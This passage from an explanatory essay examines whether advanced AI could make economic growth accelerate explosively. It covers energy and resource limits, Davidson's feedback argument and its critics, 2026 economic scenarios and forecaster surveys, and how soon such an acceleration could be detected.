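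Some infinities are also harmless because they come only from how people measure capability. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent. METR's measure, the length of task that an AI can complete, behaves similarly. An infinite value would mean only that the AI handles tasks of that kind perfectly, however long they are.

### Energy, land and materials

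People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. The table shows how long growth in energy use could continue before reaching three physical limits. The first is the point at which heat from human energy use equals 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.6°C, on top of warming from greenhouse gases.

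| Limit | Multiple of current energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 | 210 | 43 | 16 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,700 | 460 | 95 | 35 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,540 | 320 | 117 |

Infinite output would require infinite energy or infinite value from each unit of energy. But physical limits allow a decade or more of explosive growth, and several decades if output keeps rising faster than energy use. Solar power would also add less heat than shown in the first row, because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

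Moving into space would not allow exponential growth forever. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. At a constant speed, the growth rate of that volume is 3 divided by the elapsed time, so it falls from 3 percent a year after 100 years to 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years.

Natural resources could slow growth much sooner if other inputs can't easily replace them. Production functions with a fixed land share assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lets output rise without limit on the same land. With a lower elasticity, land and materials limit output like any other weak link. Suppose they account for 5 percent of spending, their supply and the efficiency of their use never change, and everything else becomes unlimited (the 95 percent row of the software table). With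 an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise 20-fold, which would take about 11 years at 30 percent growth. With an elasticity of 0.2, it could only double, which would take less than three years.

That calculation is too pessimistic about resources, because people can mine more, recycle more and use less of each material. American farmland, for example, lost most of its value relative to output after 1870, while the country produced far more food. AI could help find such improvements, but carrying them out requires building mines, power lines and factories. For the next few decades, how fast these are built will probably matter more than the total amount of sunlight or ore.

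## Does the historical pattern apply to advanced AI?

The argument that AI will make growth accelerate again has three premises and a conclusion:

- Growth accelerated in the past because higher output led to more research.
- The acceleration ended because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.
- AI that can replace people would let higher output lead to more research again.
- Growth would therefore start accelerating again.

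Tom Davidson gave the fullest early version of this argument in 2021, in the Coefficient Giving report on explosive growth. He put the chance of growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 at more than 10 percent. This combines a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that growth then becomes explosive. (In an appendix he gives his overall figure as about 30 percent.)

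### What each premise needs

The historical record supports the claim that output drove past acceleration only if growth rates rose over a long period and larger populations or economies caused the rise. Garfinkel thinks the early record fits a single late shift just as well as a long rise. Davidson notes that most economic work on very long-run growth also centres on a structural change around the industrial revolution. He counts Kremer's isolated regions as evidence that population or economic size fed back into growth. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than Roodman's model predicts, which Davidson takes as evidence that something else mattered too. He concludes that the feedback was probably important but not the only cause.

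To show that falling fertility ended the acceleration, we need evidence that growth would have kept accelerating if birth rates had not fallen. The timing fits, since the growth rates of world population and world output both peaked in the 1960s. But ideas may also have become harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson compared the two explanations in several growth models. In these models, growth would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns measured in America if population had kept rising with output. Falling fertility would have ended the acceleration even if returns had diminished much less steeply.

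This comparison is only as reliable as the models, and the result can be close to the threshold. With the English land exponent for 1860, the American estimate of diminishing returns only just satisfies Kremer's condition.

Davidson also discusses a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which growth is steady because, much as in Young's model, new firms keep entering the market and dilute research spending. If Peretto is right, more researchers, human or machine, would not necessarily speed up growth. Davidson doubts the model because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population. It also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite in finite time. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the last century.

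For AI to restore the link, machines must be able to replace people in most production and research, and companies must be able to get more of these machines by spending more. Davidson's example is a company that announces robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. Nobody has such robots, and the evidence from AI research covers only part of what they would have to do. People may also keep some tasks, such as care work, because customers want a person to do them.

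Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the restored feedback outweighs diminishing returns and no bottleneck stops it before growth becomes explosive. Davidson gave less than even odds that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent, but he said he had spent very little time on that question.

### Extrapolating the curve or relying on the mechanism

Davidson offers two arguments besides the historical one. The first is that most standard models of modern growth produce explosive growth if machines can replace workers easily enough. The second, an argument from ignorance, is that growth has risen greatly in the past and economists disagree about why, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

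If we know only how often growth has jumped in the past, our estimate of the chance of another jump by 2100 depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output. If farming and industry were two jumps in about 12,000 years, the chance is little more than 1 percent. But output doubled only about 15 times in those 12,000 years, and at 3 percent growth it will double about three more times by 2100. Measured in doublings, the chance is about one in three. Neither method estimates how large the next jump would be.

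One of the two versions of the historical argument extends the curve of past growth. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. He doesn't rely on this forecast, because it assumes that higher output still leads to more people. When he adjusted the curve to start from actual recent growth of about 3.5 percent a year, the projected date of explosive growth was about 40 years later.

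The other version relies only on the mechanism. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take this approach. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

Most criticisms are much stronger against one version than the other.

| Criticism | Extending the curve | Relying on the mechanism |
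|---|---|---|
| Early figures are unreliable | Serious | Minor, because modern data can supply the parameters |
| Growth has slowed since the 1960s | Serious, because the curve requires faster growth now | Minor, because falling fertility explains it |
| History consists of a few jumps | Serious, because a jump need not follow the curve | Moderate, because it removes some of the evidence for the feedback |
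| Essential tasks may resist automation | Serious, because the curve assumes that the feedback still works | Serious |
| Factories and power stations take years to build | Serious | Serious |
| Output cannot become infinite | Fatal to the end date only | Fatal to the end date only, where there is one |

The mechanism is the better basis for a forecast, but economists fitted the standard models to a century in which higher output did not produce more workers. Better historical data would not fix this weakness. Davidson acknowledges that it is a reason to doubt what those models imply for an economy where higher output does produce more workers.

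He is less troubled by the objection that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside anything on record. Growth of 3 percent was once unprecedented too, and China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018. But China could adopt technology that other countries had already developed. Its growth shows how fast a large economy can build and reorganise, but is weak evidence of how fast anyone can make new discoveries.

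### One jump or continuing acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He sets aside economic versions of the idea as contentious but worth serious consideration. Still, one of his main points applies to them. He argues that accelerating growth now is not enough to show that growth will keep accelerating, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. He calls extending von Foerster's population curve a "Malthusian mistake".

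That example is strong evidence against extending a curve. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism, which explains why population left the curve. But few people in 1960 expected the feedback to fail because of birth rates, and a different part of it could fail in an automated economy.

In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI wrote that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work, even with strong diminishing returns to ideas. He added that under weaker assumptions, growth could still be up to ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. He called accelerating growth the norm for most of human history and mentioned China's growth of 10 percent a year.

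Thorstad replied that Sevilla was confusing accelerating growth, where the growth rate keeps rising, with accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level and stays there, such as 10 percent every year. He called Sevilla's description of history "deeply misleading" because the record might show only shifts from slower to faster modes of growth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that a long series of such shifts sounds very much like acceleration.

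Thorstad is right about China, and right that tenfold faster growth need not be accelerating. Both sides claim too much about history, because the data before 1500 are too poor to establish that acceleration was the norm, and a single jump poorly explains the long rise in growth after 1500.

A single jump in the growth rate could still transform the economy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggested using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. That takes growth of about 26 percent a year, and the rate need not rise during the decade. At a constant 30 percent, output would be 14 times as large after ten years and 190 times as large after twenty. Someone who expects only such a jump has to show that automation will be fast and broad enough, but not that research speeds up further research.

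### What developers and economists expect

The most detailed recent scenarios describe a jump of this kind. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Charles Jones (of the research equation) and colleagues modelled the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. They describe three scenarios without assigning probabilities. The table also draws on two news reports, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*.

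| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI by 2030 | Does 4% of tasks in the economy | Can do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it | Does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Growth by 2030 | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |

In the extreme scenario, the 15 percent growth comes mainly from machines taking over existing cognitive work, and very little comes from faster research. Growth would fall back once that transfer slowed, unless robots or faster research became the main source of growth. AI increases the amount of research, but physical tasks limit it, and the resulting ideas raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out important feedback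 between research and automation and cannot produce a singularity, so it probably understates the effect of faster research.

The extreme scenario also shows that AI could greatly affect workers without any self-sustaining acceleration. By 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher.

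Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to those of the substantial scenario.

Economists have generally expected AI to raise growth much less than people close to the AI industry have. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) cites a collection of published forecasts in which almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while some people close to the industry expect up to 30 percent.

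Such gaps have largely persisted after debate. In a 2022 tournament, 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The organisers rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and predicting the other group's answers. The forecasters' median estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

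The writer in Asterisk, who is sceptical of explosive growth, thinks that both sides have weak evidence and that people therefore fall back on their existing beliefs. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either ordinary growth or growth heading towards infinity, depending on its assumptions. The criticism is fair when applied to the forecasts but less so when applied to the models, which at least show what would have to be measured, such as how fast the share of tasks left to people is shrinking.

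A newer survey suggests that the gap is smaller among people who have not published bold forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of yearly US growth, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

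| | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups agree almost exactly about the next few years. They differ more about the 2040s, but Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between them. Most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes concerned how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Settling how fast AI is improving would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

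The economists' 3.5 percent is strikingly low for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. They most often explained it by saying that companies take decades to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons could explain slow growth in 2030, but adoption delays are a weaker explanation for slow growth fifteen or twenty years after such machines appear. In the models with research feedback, growth stays that low for so long only if essential tasks remain hard to automate or machines remain scarce.

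The survey is limited evidence of what AI developers think. Only 27 respondents worked in the AI industry, and the "AI experts" also included 25 policy researchers. Fewer than one in thirty of the experts invited took part. A median forecast can also leave out a small chance of much faster growth. The typical AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 9.3 percent a year if AI progressed rapidly. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

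### What current data can show

US output grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1 percent, according to figures Karger and colleagues gave their respondents. Neither rate is unusual. Korinek and colleagues add that AI has had fairly small effects on employment so far, although its use has grown rapidly. They point out that this fits the modest scenario, but also the very beginning of the extreme one, because the three scenarios differ little until after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, its adoption and the resulting productivity gains are growing.

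A large increase in growth would show up in output figures quickly, but a small one could take decades. If growth in a typical year differs from its average by 2 percentage points, a lasting increase of half a point would take about 64 years to stand out clearly from this year-to-year variation. An increase of 2 points would take about four years, and growth of 15 percent would be obvious within a year.

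Showing that growth is accelerating is harder, because the growth rate has to keep rising. On a curve like Roodman's, an economy that starts at 3 percent growth takes about 30 years to reach 6 percent. That is an average increase of 0.1 percentage points a year, which any recession would hide.

It would also be hard to tell what caused a rise in growth. Building data centres adds to output even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive. Productivity growth is a better guide, but it can speed up for a few years and then slow again. Information technology added about 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the late 1990s, according to an estimate cited by Karger and colleagues, but it did not start a self-sustaining acceleration.

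An acceleration might show up in AI progress before it shows up in GDP. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell whether AI is improving exponentially or accelerating towards a singularity. They treat progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average rate of arrival is constant under exponential growth, whereas under acceleration each improvement makes the next arrive sooner. They assume the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. The table shows when this observer could decide with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. It assumes that AI is in fact accelerating, that B is 0.39 and that the initial growth rate implies a doubling time of 4.5 months.

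| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left before the singularity | Speed of progress by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | about 90 times |

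Small improvements give an earlier warning because there are more of them to observe. When improvements are small, halving their size means the observer needs about 59 percent more of them to decide, but they arrive twice as often, so the decision comes about a fifth sooner. If progress comes in a few large leaps, the observer can't be sure until most of the time before the singularity has passed.

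The dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume unrealistically favourable conditions. In practice, observers see new models and test scores, but not every underlying improvement. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest but don't prove that observers need to observe about 59 percent more improvements if they also have to estimate the starting rate. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect every case, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as steady growth. The change would appear in GDP even later, because companies have to put better AI to use before it affects output.
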